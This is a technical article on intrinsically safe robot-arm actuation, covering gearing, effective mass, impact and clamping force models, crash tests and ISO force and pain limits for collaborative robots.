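# Intrinsically safe robot actuation and the tradeoff between safety and task force

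## What intrinsic safety means in a robot arm

Intrinsically safe actuation is an approach to building robot arms in which the motors, gears, springs and clutches themselves limit how badly the arm can hurt a person. An actuator is the assembly that moves one joint: a motor, usually a gearbox, and sometimes a spring or clutch between the gearbox and the link, the rigid segment that the joint carries. If those parts can deliver only a modest force, and little mass moves with them, then a dead sensor or a programming error can do only modest damage. Engineers apply the phrase to arms meant to work near people. (In electrical engineering it has an unrelated meaning, where intrinsically safe equipment cannot ignite an explosive gas.)

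Making an arm intrinsically safe limits its strength. An arm needs enough force to hold up itself and its payload, and to push or pull as its job requires. All of this counts as its task force, and the motors and gears that apply it to a crate or a door handle can just as readily apply it to a person's arm. The practical question is how much protection remains once the arm is strong enough to be useful.

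### Where the line runs

A robot arm is intrinsically safe to the extent that its mechanics and motor size limit the harm it can do, whatever the controller commands. Active safety depends on sensors, software and powered reactions, such as a camera system that stops the arm when someone approaches. Many robots have both. Intrinsic safety is the protection that remains if every sensor fails and the controller issues the worst possible command at the worst moment, whether because of a bug, an intruder or a badly trained policy.

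Vermeulen and Wisse (2010), in *Intrinsically Safe Robot Arm*, use the strictest definition, under which the arm should be unable to cause pain even with the worst control signal. Whitney sets a weaker requirement in *A Passively Safe and Gravity Counterbalanced Anthropomorphic Robot Arm*, where a "passively safe" robot has actuators that are physically incapable of causing injury. Pain starts well before injury, so two arms of very different strength could both be called intrinsically safe, and the claim means little unless the maker states the threshold.

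A speed limit enforced only by software does not make a robot arm intrinsically safe, because the arm is still physically able to exceed it. The 2006 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, offered three alternative conditions for letting people and robots work together, one of which was a tool speed of at most 0.25 m/s. An arm that runs away at 2 m/s carries 64 times the kinetic energy it had at 0.25 m/s. Vermeulen and Wisse instead chose motors and gearing that keep even the unloaded top speed below their limit, so no command can make the arm exceed it.

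Padding gives a robot arm some intrinsic protection because it is mechanical and works without power, but it doesn't reduce the mass behind it or weaken the motor. In *Towards A Human-Centered Intrinsically-Safe Robotic Manipulator*, Zinn, Khatib and colleagues estimated that the PUMA 560, a conventional industrial arm, would need a cover more than five inches thick to make a 1 m/s collision acceptable. That thickness is probably too high. They used the Head Injury Criterion, a car-crash measure computed from head acceleration over time. In *Requirements for Safe Robots*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009) report that a 2004 paper from the same group entered acceleration in m/s² where the formula expects multiples of g, which inflates the criterion's value about 300-fold. The five-inch estimate appears to share this error. Even with a corrected thickness, relying on padding alone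 remains open to objection because the arm's mass and motor strength are unchanged.

Similar caution applies to collaborative robots, or cobots, the lightweight, round-edged arms that manufacturers sell for work outside a cage. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, warn that people assume the design is inherently safe and then install too few other safeguards. The 2025 revision of the standard's second part, ISO 10218-2, accordingly treats only an application as collaborative, never the robot by itself. The application matters because a gripper with an edge, or a sharp workpiece, concentrates the same force on a smaller patch of skin, so an arm whose motors make contact with its blunt forearm safe can still injure someone when it holds a knife.

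### Origins

Safety in industrial robotics traditionally meant preventing contact between robots and people, for instance with zones that isolate the robot (Farajtabar and Charbonneau, 2024, *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). An arm inside a cage could be as heavy, stiff and fast as its work required.

In the late 1980s, researchers at MIT built the Whole-Arm Manipulator, which drove its joints through cables instead of high-ratio gears. It had low inertia and was backdrivable, meaning a person could move it by pushing on it. In 1995, Gill Pratt and Matthew Williamson described the series elastic actuator, which has a spring between the gearbox and the link. A few years later, Zinn and colleagues made safety the main argument for such a spring. They moved the large motors to the base of the arm, coupled them elastically to the joints, and left only small,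 quick motors at the joints. This cut the effective joint inertia of their two-joint prototype almost tenfold.

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2010) soon challenged the case for springs in *New insights concerning intrinsic joint elasticity for safety*, complaining that the discussion had been one-sided. They found that adding joint elasticity to full-scale robots did not reduce impact forces compared with conventional joints that were already considerably flexible.

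### From the motor to the hand

Electric motors spin fast and push weakly for their weight, so nearly every arm puts a gearbox between motor and joint. The gear ratio N is the number of motor turns per turn of the joint. The joint turns N times more slowly than the motor and, friction aside, N times more forcefully:

joint torque = N × motor torque

Vermeulen and Wisse put the efficiency of their gearbox at 70% and the pulley stage after it at 80%, so after friction losses a little over half of the ideal torque reaches the joint.

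Torque becomes force through a lever arm, the perpendicular distance from the joint's axis to the line along which the force acts. With the arm at rest and only one joint pushing,

hand force = joint torque ÷ lever arm

A joint that produces 35 N·m can press with 50 N at a hand 0.7 m away. The same torque gives 350 N at 0.1 m from the axis, where a person's fingers might be. The lever arm also shrinks when a robot arm straightens and pushes along its own length, a singular configuration in which small joint torques can produce very large forces.

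The gearbox also changes how heavy the motor feels from outside. Take hold of the link and try to accelerate the joint. The rotor, the spinning part of the motor, has to accelerate N times as much as the joint does, which takes N times the torque at the motor's shaft. Seen from the joint, the gearbox multiplies that torque by N again. The two factors together give the reflected inertia:

reflected inertia = N² × rotor inertia

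Doubling the gear ratio doubles the joint's strength and quadruples the rotor's contribution to its inertia. Zinn and colleagues write that the gear ratios in most systems more than double the effective inertia of the whole arm.

### Effective mass

When a robot arm hits a person, the mass that matters is the effective mass at the point of contact, not the arm's total mass. Effective mass measures how hard it is to change that point's motion in the direction of the blow. It equals a force applied to the point in that direction divided by the resulting acceleration. For an arm swinging about a single joint, it is the total inertia about the joint divided by the square of the distance to the contact point. Vermeulen and Wisse calculate an inertia of 1.15 kg·m² about the shoulder of their stretched arm, which gives an effective mass of 1.8 kg at the hand, 0.8 m from the shoulder, and about 7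 kg at the elbow, halfway along.

With several joints the calculation needs two matrices, both of which change with posture. The inertia matrix M relates the accelerations of the joints to the torques needed to produce them. With stiff gearboxes, each motor's reflected inertia adds to its joint's entry on the diagonal of M. The Jacobian J converts joint speeds into the velocity of the contact point, and its transpose Jᵀ converts a force at that point into joint torques. For a direction u, written as a vector of length one,

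effective mass = 1 ÷ (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

The expression in brackets gives the contact point's acceleration along u when a force of one newton pushes it in that direction. From right to left, Jᵀ converts the force into joint torques, M⁻¹ converts the torques into joint accelerations, J converts those into the acceleration of the contact point, and uᵀ takes the component along u. Acceleration per newton is the inverse of mass, so the formula divides by this expression.

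Direction matters a great deal. The Stanford lecture slides *Inertial Properties* apply the formula to an arm with two joints and two masses. Suppose each link is 1 m long, with 3 kg at the elbow and 1 kg at the hand, and ignore the motors. With the elbow bent at a right angle, a push across the forearm moves only the hand, and the effective mass is 1 kg. A push along the forearm has to move the elbow as well and meets 4 kg. Open the elbow to within 10 degrees of straight, push along the upper arm, and the answer is about 25 kg, six times what the arm weighs. (An arm in that posture can barely move its hand in that direction, which limits the speed of a blow.)

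ISO's guidance for collaborative robots uses a simpler estimate, the payload plus half the moving mass. For the same arm carrying no payload, that comes to 2 kg in every posture. Zanella and colleagues point out that this estimate often slows the robot unnecessarily and in some postures understates the danger.

Gearing can matter more than all of this. A rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² behind a 100:1 gearbox has a reflected inertia of 0.0001 × 100², or 1 kg·m². At a hand 0.7 m from the joint, this adds an effective mass of 1 ÷ 0.7², or about 2 kg. Behind a 10:1 gearbox, the same rotor adds a negligible 0.02 kg, but the joint has a tenth of the torque. If the motor produces 0.5 N·m, the arm with the 100:1 gearbox can press with about 71 N at the hand, enough to hold up 7 kg if the arm itself weighed nothing. With the 10:1 gearbox, it can press with about 7 N and hold up about 0.7 kg.

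A second drawback of the low ratio is that the same motor can now drive the joint up to ten times as fast, which matters under a worst-case command. Vermeulen and Wisse instead used a total reduction of 380:1 to limit joint speed. A reduction that large multiplies rotor inertia by 144,400, so even a rotor with an inertia of a millionth of a kg·m² would add 0.14 kg·m² at the joint. Their design was practical only because the motors are so small.

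The two hazards are impact and crushing. In an impact, a moving arm strikes someone and the peak force passes within a small fraction of a second. The danger depends on the arm's speed and effective mass. In crushing, the arm keeps pressing on a body part that a wall, a table or another link prevents from moving away. Mass hardly matters in this case, and the danger depends on joint torque, lever arm and posture. A feature that reduces one hazard may not reduce the other. For example, using a smaller rotor with the same torque softens an impact but doesn't change the crushing force.

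### Three arms against the definition

An arm with stiff gearboxes and a torque sensor in every joint can feel light to a hand that guides it, because its controller measures outside forces and gives way to them. As Zinn and colleagues explain, this works only within the control bandwidth, the range of frequencies in which the controller can respond. In faster contact, a person feels the arm's own inertia and the reflected inertia of its motors. A knock on the head is that fast. Haddadin and colleagues drove the DLR-Lightweight Robot III, a 14 kg arm from the German Aerospace Center with torque sensors in all seven joints, into a crash-test dummy's head at 2 m/s, and the force peak lasted 6 to 10 milliseconds. The softness that the sensors provide is active safety, so it doesn't make the arm intrinsically safe.

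Yet in those tests, every injury index for the DLR arm was far down in the lowest-risk band. Haddadin and colleagues attribute this mainly to speed, since 2 m/s is slow compared with the car crashes for which researchers devised the indices. The arm's gears and torque sensors also flex slightly, enough to decouple the rotor from the link during impact. Neither effect needs a working controller, so much of the protection in a free impact, where the head can move away, is intrinsic. The arm has no such protection against crushing. It can lift about 14 kg, roughly its own weight, so it can press with well over 100 N.

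An arm whose motors are too weak to hurt anyone comes closest to being fully intrinsically safe. Vermeulen and Wisse chose shoulder motors rated at 4.5 W each, which turn their joints at about 1 rad/s with at most 8.9 N·m of torque. Springs carry the weight of the arm and load, so these motors can still move 1.2 kg over 0.8 m in 1.5 s. Lens (2012) also advises considering low-power motors, because sensors, hardware and software can all fail. However, Vermeulen and Wisse's arm can press with more than their own limit of 50 N at contact points within about 25 cm of the shoulder. The force can be much higher when the arm is nearly straight, a problem they left for later prototypes.

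The spring-jointed arm is hard to classify because it yields to the touch with the power off but can still strike harder than its motor speed suggests. If the motor starts turning at a constant speed, the link lags behind and the spring winds up. The spring is tightest when the link reaches the motor's speed, so it keeps pulling, and by the time it has fully unwound the link is moving twice as fast as the motor. Winding the joint backwards first can add more speed. In *Optimal Control for maximizing Link Velocity of Robotic Variable Stiffness Joints*, Haddadin, Weis and colleagues calculated a speed gain of up to 2.7 for one such joint, the DLR QA-Joint. They measured link speeds of about twice the motor's, which gives the link about four times the kinetic energy it would have at the motor's speed.

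Designers often want this extra speed. Wolf and Hirzinger (2008) presented it as improving the joint's performance, which it does when the arm throws a ball. But Mansfeld and Haddadin, in *A comparison of braking strategies for elastic joint robots*, note that high link speeds make injury more likely if the arm hits someone. Vermeulen and Wisse left springs out of their drives for this reason and coupled geared motors directly to the joints. A spring-jointed arm can still meet the definition, but its designer cannot take the motor's top speed as the limit. The calculation has to include the most energy the spring can store before it reaches its mechanical stop.

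## Impact: how contact force is predicted and limited

Engineers estimate the force of a robot's impact by modelling the robot and the struck body part as two masses joined by a spring, which represents the tissue that compresses between them. The robot's mass, mR, is its effective mass at the point of contact. The body's mass, mH, is the mass that moves with the struck part, about 4 to 5 kg for a head. The spring's stiffness, K, is the force needed per metre of compression, although a real impact compresses tissue by only millimetres. The model describes a free impact, in which the person can move away.

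### Two masses and a spring

Suppose the robot arrives at speed v and the person is standing still. The spring compresses, slowing the robot and pushing the body part along, until both move at the same speed. At that moment the spring is at its shortest and the force peaks. The total momentum hasn't changed, so

common speed = v × mR ÷ (mR + mH)

At this speed the two masses have less kinetic energy between them than the robot brought with it. The missing energy is ½ × m × v², where m is the reduced mass:

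m = mR × mH ÷ (mR + mH)

The reduced mass is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. All the missing energy is now in the spring, and a spring under force F stores F² ÷ 2K. Setting the two equal gives the peak force:

F = v × √(K × mR × mH ÷ (mR + mH))

ISO's guidance reaches the same result by assuming that the robot and the body part don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues point out that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before the two can separate.

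The upper jaw is one of the weaker bones of the face. Haddadin and colleagues put its stiffness at about 100,000 N/m and its breaking force at 660 N. In their crash tests, the DLR-Lightweight Robot III had an effective mass of about 4 kg. Against a 4 kg head, the reduced mass is 2 kg and the force is 447 N per m/s of speed, so the jaw breaks at about 1.5 m/s. The arm can reach 2.7 m/s. Intrinsic safety has to allow for the worst command, so the calculation must use that top speed, which gives a force of about 1,200 N. By this estimate the arm is not intrinsically safe for a person's face. The estimate is probably pessimistic, because the researchers deliberately chose high stiffness values.

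Speed has the strongest effect on the force because everything else is under the square root. To halve the force of this impact, a designer could halve the speed, cut the contact stiffness to a quarter, or cut the arm's effective mass to a seventh, from 4 kg to about 0.6 kg.

### Why extra mass soon stops mattering

As mR grows, the reduced mass approaches mH and the force approaches a ceiling:

maximum force = v × √(K × mH)

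A robot of limited mass produces a fixed share of that maximum, whatever the speed or stiffness:

share of maximum force = √(mR ÷ (mR + mH))

Haddadin and colleagues call this share the inertial saturation coefficient. The table lists it for a 4 kg head, along with the impact speed at which the upper jaw would break, calculated from the stiffness and breaking force above.

| Robot's effective mass | Share of maximum force | Speed that breaks the upper jaw |
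|---|---|---|
| 0.4 kg | 30% | 3.5 m/s |
| 1 kg | 45% | 2.3 m/s |
| 4 kg | 71% | 1.5 m/s |
| 17 kg | 90% | 1.2 m/s |
| 67 kg | 97% | 1.1 m/s |
| 1,870 kg | 99.9% | 1.0 m/s |

The last two rows give the effective masses of two industrial robots that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested. One mass is 28 times the other, yet the predicted forces differ by about 3%. Haddadin and colleagues compare being hit by an infinitely heavy robot at 2 m/s to walking into a wall at that speed (7.2 km/h).

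Because contact force saturates at high effective mass, changes in mass matter most when the arm is already light. Reducing effective mass from 17 kg to 4 kg takes a great deal of engineering but lowers the force on a head by only about a fifth, while going from 4 kg to 0.4 kg lowers it by more than half. If a 100:1 gearbox adds 2 kg to a hand with an effective mass of 1 kg, the force rises by almost 50%. Adding the same 2 kg to a 17 kg arm raises it by 1%.

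The maximum force also depends on the body part. ISO's guidance gives the thigh the mass of the whole body, 75 kg, because a standing person can't pull a leg back from a blow. A 4 kg robot arm hitting a thigh produces only 22% of the maximum force, so a light arm helps much more there than against a head. A forearm counts as 2 kg, so the same robot arm hitting one produces 82% of the maximum.

The formula covers only the first few milliseconds of an impact, and a heavy robot can still do harm after that. A two-tonne arm barely slows down when it hits someone, so it can go on to knock the person over or push them into a wall. Haddadin and colleagues left such secondary impacts for later research.

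### The Head Injury Criterion and the missing g

Early work on collisions with robots mostly measured danger with the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) instead of force. It is defined as

HIC = T × (average head acceleration over T)^2.5

where T is a time interval in seconds and the acceleration is in multiples of g, 9.81 m/s². Analysts use whichever interval gives the highest value, up to 36 milliseconds in the version DLR used. The exponent makes a short, violent jolt count for more than a long, gentle one that changes the head's speed by the same amount. On the scale in Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2007), *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a HIC of 650 corresponds to a 5% chance of serious injury and 1,000 to a 20% chance. Serious here means level 3 or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from no injury to death.

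The speed the head gains is its average acceleration multiplied by T. In the spring model, that gain is proportional to the robot's speed, while the duration of contact doesn't depend on speed. HIC therefore rises with v^2.5.

In 2004, Zinn's group and one other group calculated the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) without dividing acceleration by g, which multiplied their values by 9.81^2.5, or about 300. Because HIC rises with impact speed as v^2.5, the error made the calculated safe speed too low by a factor of 9.81. Haddadin and colleagues published a correction in 2007.

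A light joint with an effective mass of 1.3 kg and a rubber cover with a stiffness of 5,000 N/m can strike a 4 kg head at nearly 20 m/s before the head injury criterion (HIC) exceeds 100. Calculating HIC with acceleration in m/s² instead of g wrongly lowers this limit to about 2 m/s, which looks sensible for a robot. At the correct limit, the peak force would be about 1,360 N, twice what breaks an upper jaw, and the cover would have to compress by 27 cm. Bones and skin would fail at speeds far below the one that HIC allows.

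The mistake made brain injury look like the main danger at ordinary robot speeds, and so overstated the benefit of any design that lowered HIC. A blunt free impact is better judged by whether it breaks a facial bone, bruises or cuts the skin, or causes pain.

### The crash tests

DLR's tests provide the best evidence of what happens when real robot arms hit heads. Haddadin and colleagues tested the Lightweight Robot III at the crash-test centre of the German Automobile Club (ADAC), using a Hybrid III dummy, the standard model for frontal car crashes. The arm carried a 1 kg impactor with force and acceleration sensors, and they tested it at five speeds from 0.2 to 2 m/s. Injury scores were low for the head, neck and chest.

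The group then tested three KUKA industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg, with effective masses of 12, 67 and 1,870 kg in the direction of impact. Certified crash tests are expensive, so these robots hit a mock-up that the researchers had built to give the same HIC and forces as the dummy's head. The two heavier robots produced nearly the same HIC at the same speed, as expected from saturation. The smallest produced a lower HIC than even the DLR arm, because its tool mount broke away on impact and left only 1.4 kg in the collision.

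The researchers also ran the largest robot faster. It reached a HIC of 135 at 2.9 m/s and 246 at 3.7 m/s, which correspond to a 1.2% and a 3.6% chance of serious head injury. Scaling the slower result by v^2.5 predicts 248 for the faster run, so the simple model works well here. The same rule gives about 53 at 2 m/s. *The "DLR Crash Report"* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2009) set out to verify the group's earlier results with ADAC's standardised equipment, and the second part proposed a standard set of robot crash tests.

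The measured forces were in the kilonewton range, and Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2008), in *The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, concluded that facial fractures can occur at typical robot speeds. In the 2009 simulations, 0.5 to 1 m/s was fast enough for a heavy robot to break most of the facial and cranial bones examined. The frontal bone, behind the forehead, withstood impacts at up to about 2 m/s.

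Those fracture speeds are uncertain, so the researchers compared their model with drop tests on cadaver heads. For a head falling at 2 m/s, which carries about 10 J, the model predicts a peak force of 4.4 kN and a broken frontal bone, but fractures were unusual below 50 J in the drop tests. The model treats bone as equally stiff from the first touch, whereas real contact starts softly. The researchers estimated the resulting overestimate at roughly a factor of two. Other cadaver studies found frontal bone fractures at 37 J, and at only 2 to 3 kN where the contact area was small. A fracture speed from such a model is best read as a cautious lower estimate, at least for blunt surfaces.

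Haddadin and colleagues also let the Lightweight Robot III hit a volunteer. The arm struck the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 m/s and the head at up to 1.5 m/s, and it was programmed to keep following its path after contact. The volunteer was not injured. The test shows that an ordinary person can take blows from this arm at speeds far above what regulators then allowed, but the group's claim that it is the ultimate proof of extremely low risk is too strong for a test on one willing adult.

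### Too fast to react

At 2 m/s, the force on the dummy's head lasted 6 to 10 milliseconds and peaked about halfway through, so a controller has 3 to 5 milliseconds to lower the peak.

Haddadin and colleagues tested whether a robot could reduce injury by detecting a collision and reacting to it. One detection scheme compared the measured joint torques with those predicted by a model of the arm. It responded too late because the shock has to travel through the arm before the joint torque rises, and by then the force on the head had nearly gone. They then triggered the reaction directly from the accelerometer in the impactor, which is about as fast as detection can be. The robot switched control modes within a millisecond, but the injury values were the same as with no reaction.

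By a rough calculation, stopping an effective mass of 4 kg from 2 m/s within 3 to 5 milliseconds would take between 1,600 and 2,700 N at the hand. This arm can lift about 14 kg, so its motors can supply at most a tenth of that force. Softening the joints further didn't lower the peak force either.

The strongest argument for intrinsic limits on impact is that once a hard blow to the head begins, only the robot's speed, moving mass and surface matter. Active safety can help only before contact, by slowing the robot or keeping it away from people. Soft body parts such as the upper arm make the impact last longer, which gives a fast reaction more chance to help.

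### Soft covers

The DLR group did find one remedy that works during a hard impact, which is to cover the robot with something soft. The spring model gives the distance over which the cover and the tissue together must yield to keep the force below F:

total compression = m × v² ÷ F

With a reduced mass of 2 kg and a speed of 2 m/s, keeping the force under the jaw's fracture limit of 660 N takes 12 mm of compression. The jaw and its tissue supply a little over half of that, and an ideal cover must supply the other 5 or 6 mm. Keeping the force under 50 N, which some robot designers use as the onset of pain, takes 16 cm. A cover of reasonable thickness can therefore prevent a fracture at this speed, but not pain. At 0.5 m/s, the 50 N limit takes only 1 cm, because the distance is proportional to the square of the speed.

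In *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics*, Park, Haddadin and colleagues modelled a foam-covered robot hitting a forehead at 2 m/s. They gave the robot an effective mass of 10 kg and, as a bad case, a surface with a radius of curvature of only 15 mm. They assumed that skin tears when its tensile stress exceeds 1 MPa and bruises when the impact energy exceeds 2.52 J per square centimetre.

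In the model, a 10 mm cover prevented tears but not bruises, even with the best choice of material. At about 15 mm, a polystyrene foam with an elastic modulus near 27 MPa prevented both. A much stiffer cover produces high stress before it has compressed far. A much softer one flattens completely during the blow, and the stress then jumps because the foam no longer cushions the hard shell. Park and colleagues assume that foam is fully compressed once it has lost 80% of its thickness.

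The model's predicted forces closely matched those measured in cadaver experiments, with and without padding, up to the point of fracture. The bruise threshold is less reliable because bleeding under the skin can begin below it. Still, 15 mm of ordinary foam is a modest addition to an arm, and much less than the five inches Zinn and colleagues estimated for the PUMA 560.

The wrong foam may reduce contact force only slightly. Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2026), in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that placing 30 mm of very soft foam over a force-measuring device lowered the measured force of their robot's impact by only about 20%.

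### From a force limit to a speed limit

In 2016, ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots that lists limits on force and pressure for 29 places on the body. It applies them in a mode called power and force limiting, in which a moving robot may touch people as long as it stays below the limits. Turning the impact formula around gives the permitted speed:

maximum speed = maximum force ÷ √(K × m)

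Rustler and colleagues give the values for the back of the hand, a common worst case in industry. The force limit is 140 N for sustained pressing and 280 N for a brief impact, and the stiffness is 75,000 N/m. They take the mass behind the hand to be that of the whole arm, 5.6 kg. With these values, a robot with an effective mass of 5.5 kg may move at about 0.6 m/s, and one with an effective mass of 1 kg may move at 1.1 m/s. Any payload raises the effective mass and lowers the permitted speed.

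The same limit can be expressed as energy. At 280 N the tissue of the hand stores U = F² ÷ 2K, about half a joule, and

maximum speed = √(2U) × √(1 ÷ mR + 1 ÷ mH)

(In the paper by Zanella and colleagues, the last form of this equation has U where √(2U) belongs. With that slip, the answer for the heavier robot would be 0.3 m/s.)

The specification doubles its pressing limits for impacts shorter than half a second, on the grounds that tissue tolerates more when the load is brief. It does not raise the limits for the skull, forehead and face. According to a presentation from Fraunhofer IFF, a German institute for factory automation, the specification prohibits impacts to the head and neck.

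Permitted contact speeds vary widely between body parts. Zanella and colleagues computed them for a Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, averaging over many postures and directions. The arm may strike a chest at 1.5 m/s but a face at only 0.22 m/s, or 0.15 m/s with ISO's simpler estimate of the robot's mass. A robot that uses ISO's estimate and can't tell which body part it is about to hit must always obey the face limit, so it approaches a person's chest at a tenth of the speed it could otherwise use.

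Most robots stay within these limits through software, which makes the protection active. Rustler and colleagues computed the expected force for each link about 25 times a second and stopped the robot only when the estimate exceeded the limit. In a mock pick-and-place task, this raised productivity by over 45% compared with stopping at every touch. For an intrinsically safe arm, the designer instead uses the formula to choose motors and gears whose top speed, including any boost from springs, stays below the limit for the arm's effective mass.

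### Pain or injury

There is a long-running dispute about what force limits should prevent. Earlier German recommendations were meant to prevent the onset of injury, which *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, published by Germany's statutory accident insurance (DGUV), describes as swelling or a minor bruise. DGUV's institute derived those first values from a search of the literature and injury databases. It then commissioned a study of pain from the University of Mainz.

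DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes tests on 100 volunteers. A machine pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against each volunteer with steadily rising force, and the volunteer pushed a button when it began to hurt. ISO/TS 15066 drew on these measurements and the earlier recommendations.

The argument for using pain as the limit rests largely on the lack of a better measure. Pain starts before injury, so a robot that doesn't cause pain is very unlikely to injure people. Researchers can also measure pain in living volunteers, but they can't ethically test how hard a blow must be to injure them. Zanella and colleagues note that data on mild injury come mainly from cadavers, dummies and reconstructed accidents, none of which reliably show when minor damage begins in a living person.

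Critics object that pain is subjective and that the limits reduce performance too much. Demaitre (2016), in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research*, reported the view that the onset of pain is an unsuitable threshold because it would restrict permitted force and pressure too much. KAN (2014), the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, wanted standards to classify severity by the mechanical stress that causes the pain, not by the pain itself. Haddadin and colleagues had earlier criticized the 2006 edition of ISO 10218 for having no biomechanical basis. That edition required robots to stay within one of three limits, which were a speed of 0.25 m/s (reached by an object falling about 3 mm), a power of 80 W, or a force of 150 N. They judged the force and speed limits more than ten times too strict for blunt impacts. They conceded that the rule was also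 meant to keep robots slow enough for people to step aside, and that sharp tools would need even lower limits.

Whether a contact limit should prevent pain or only fractures seems to depend mainly on how often contact happens. A worker whom a robot bumps several times a shift has good reason to insist that it doesn't hurt, but a limit that permits a painful knock and no fracture is easier to defend for a motor that runs away once in ten years. Intrinsic safety is mostly about such rare failures. An arm that is physically unable to break a bone can be considerably stronger than one that is unable to cause pain, which needs very weak motors or very little speed.

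### Whose pain, and over what area

The pressure at which people begin to feel pain varies widely. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han et al., 2022) reports measurements of this pressure in volunteers. At the first body point listed, the average was 42 N/cm², but the most sensitive 5% felt pain at 7 N/cm² or less, and the least sensitive person felt it at 127 N/cm². A limit set at the average would allow almost six times the pressure that already hurts the most sensitive 5%.

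Those differences are only among people fit enough to take part, such as the healthy adults who volunteered in Mainz. Haddadin and colleagues warn that their fracture data can't be applied to children or the elderly. ISO 10218-2 deals with this by excluding any setting that the public or non-working adults have access to (ISO, 2025). Meeting the limits in a factory therefore doesn't show that a robot is safe around a toddler or a frail person at home.

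Force alone is also a poor measure of danger when the contact area is small. Haddadin and colleagues report that a knife penetrates bare skin at an average of 76.5 N, and three layers of clothing at 173 N. Both figures are below the 280 N that the specification allows in an impact to the hand, and the first is well below the 140 N it allows for pressing. The specification therefore limits pressure as well as force. Where pressure is the tighter limit, doubling the contact area doubles the permitted force and, by the formula, the permitted speed.

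Energy cannot replace pressure as a predictor of pain. In an example from Zanella and colleagues, a needle causes sharp pain, while a foam ball that delivers the same energy causes little or none.

### Newer measurements and the 2025 standard

Researchers had little direct evidence on the pain of impacts when ISO published ISO/TS 15066, but they have since collected more. Fraunhofer IFF (2019) reported three studies of pain thresholds for clamping and impact, and described most of the specification's limits as provisional. In a later report, it used tests on more than 100 people, with a pendulum for impacts and a pressing device for clamping, to calculate new limits for all 29 body parts. It proposed them as replacements for existing values that it said came from the literature and had never been verified on human subjects, although the Mainz pressure data did come from volunteers. *Evaluation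 of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han et al., 2024) reports a South Korean clinical trial on the forces at which impacts become painful.

According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 moved the limits from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2. This gives the limits more formal standing, but the evidence behind them is the same.

For intrinsically safe arms, the more interesting change is in ISO 10218-1, which covers the robot itself. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists a new division of robots into Class I and Class II, and a test for the maximum force a Class I robot can exert. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, Class I is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and their control systems face less demanding reliability requirements. A manufacturer can now use simpler safety electronics by making a robot weaker, although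 limiting its force does not by itself limit how hard a fast-moving arm can strike.

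## Crushing: contact when the person cannot move away

An arm that strikes gently may still crush someone who can't move away. A clamped body part can't move with the blow, so its tissue has to absorb all the arm's energy, and the arm can keep pressing afterwards. Haddadin and colleagues cite a 2004 report by the United Auto Workers, an American union, which indicates that most robot injuries involve clamping.

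The contact begins with a blow, and sustained pressing may follow. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes true clamping from cases where the body part is against a surface but the force fades after the blow because the robot yields.

### The blow

The two-mass model from the previous section covers a clamped blow if the body's mass mH goes to infinity, since a hand flat on a table is as hard to move as the table. The reduced mass then equals the robot's effective mass, and

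F = v × √(K × mR)

An energy calculation gives the same result. The person cannot move away after the impact, so all of the arm's kinetic energy, ½ × mR × v², goes into compressing tissue, which stores F² ÷ 2K. The force no longer has an upper limit as the robot's effective mass increases, and quadrupling that mass always doubles the force.

The formula gives a force of about 630 N for an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg that hits an upper jaw with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m at 1 m/s. The jaw breaks at 660 N. Haddadin and colleagues simulated this case for the DLR-Lightweight Robot III and got 0.6 kN and no fracture. They also simulated clamped impacts at 2 m/s for this arm and three industrial robots. The table compares their results with the formula's.

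| Robot and total mass | Effective mass | Free jaw at 2 m/s, formula | Clamped jaw at 2 m/s, formula | Clamped jaw at 2 m/s, DLR simulation | Speed that breaks a clamped jaw, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight Robot III, 14 kg | 4 kg | 0.9 kN | 1.3 kN | 1.2 kN | 1.0 m/s |
| KUKA KR3, 54 kg | 12 kg | 1.1 kN | 2.2 kN | 2.2 kN | 0.6 m/s |
| KUKA KR6, 235 kg | 67 kg | 1.2 kN | 5.2 kN | 5.1 kN | 0.25 m/s |
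| KUKA KR500, 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 1.3 kN | 27.3 kN | 23.6 kN | 0.05 m/s |

In the simulations, every robot brakes as hard as it can from the moment of contact. This barely reduces the peak force for the lighter robots, which comes within a few hundredths of a second. For the largest robot, the peak takes about 0.2 seconds, which probably explains why the simulated force is lower than the formula's. A jaw would never experience the largest forces, because the bone breaks at 660 N. Its resistance then collapses and the robot keeps moving. Haddadin and colleagues warn that the injuries after that point could be fatal.

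The forehead is much stronger. In the same simulations, the lightweight arm pressed on a clamped frontal bone with 3.5 kN without breaking it, but all three industrial robots broke it, with forces from 6.9 to 86.3 kN.

By the formula, the old speed limit of 0.25 m/s is about right for a clamped jaw and the 235 kg robot, and five times too fast for the 2,350 kg robot. Haddadin and colleagues had judged the same limit more than ten times too strict for blunt impacts.

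Heavier robots also compress a clamped chest further. In simulations at 2 m/s, Haddadin and colleagues found that the lightweight arm compressed the chest by 14 mm, with a force of about 740 N. The 235 kg robot compressed it by 66 mm. The largest robot compressed it by 228 mm, roughly the whole depth of an adult's chest, causing an injury rated 6 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, the fatal level. Stopping with the motors instead of the brakes made the result slightly worse. Large robots are also harder to stop, because inertia grows faster than motor torque as a robot gets bigger.

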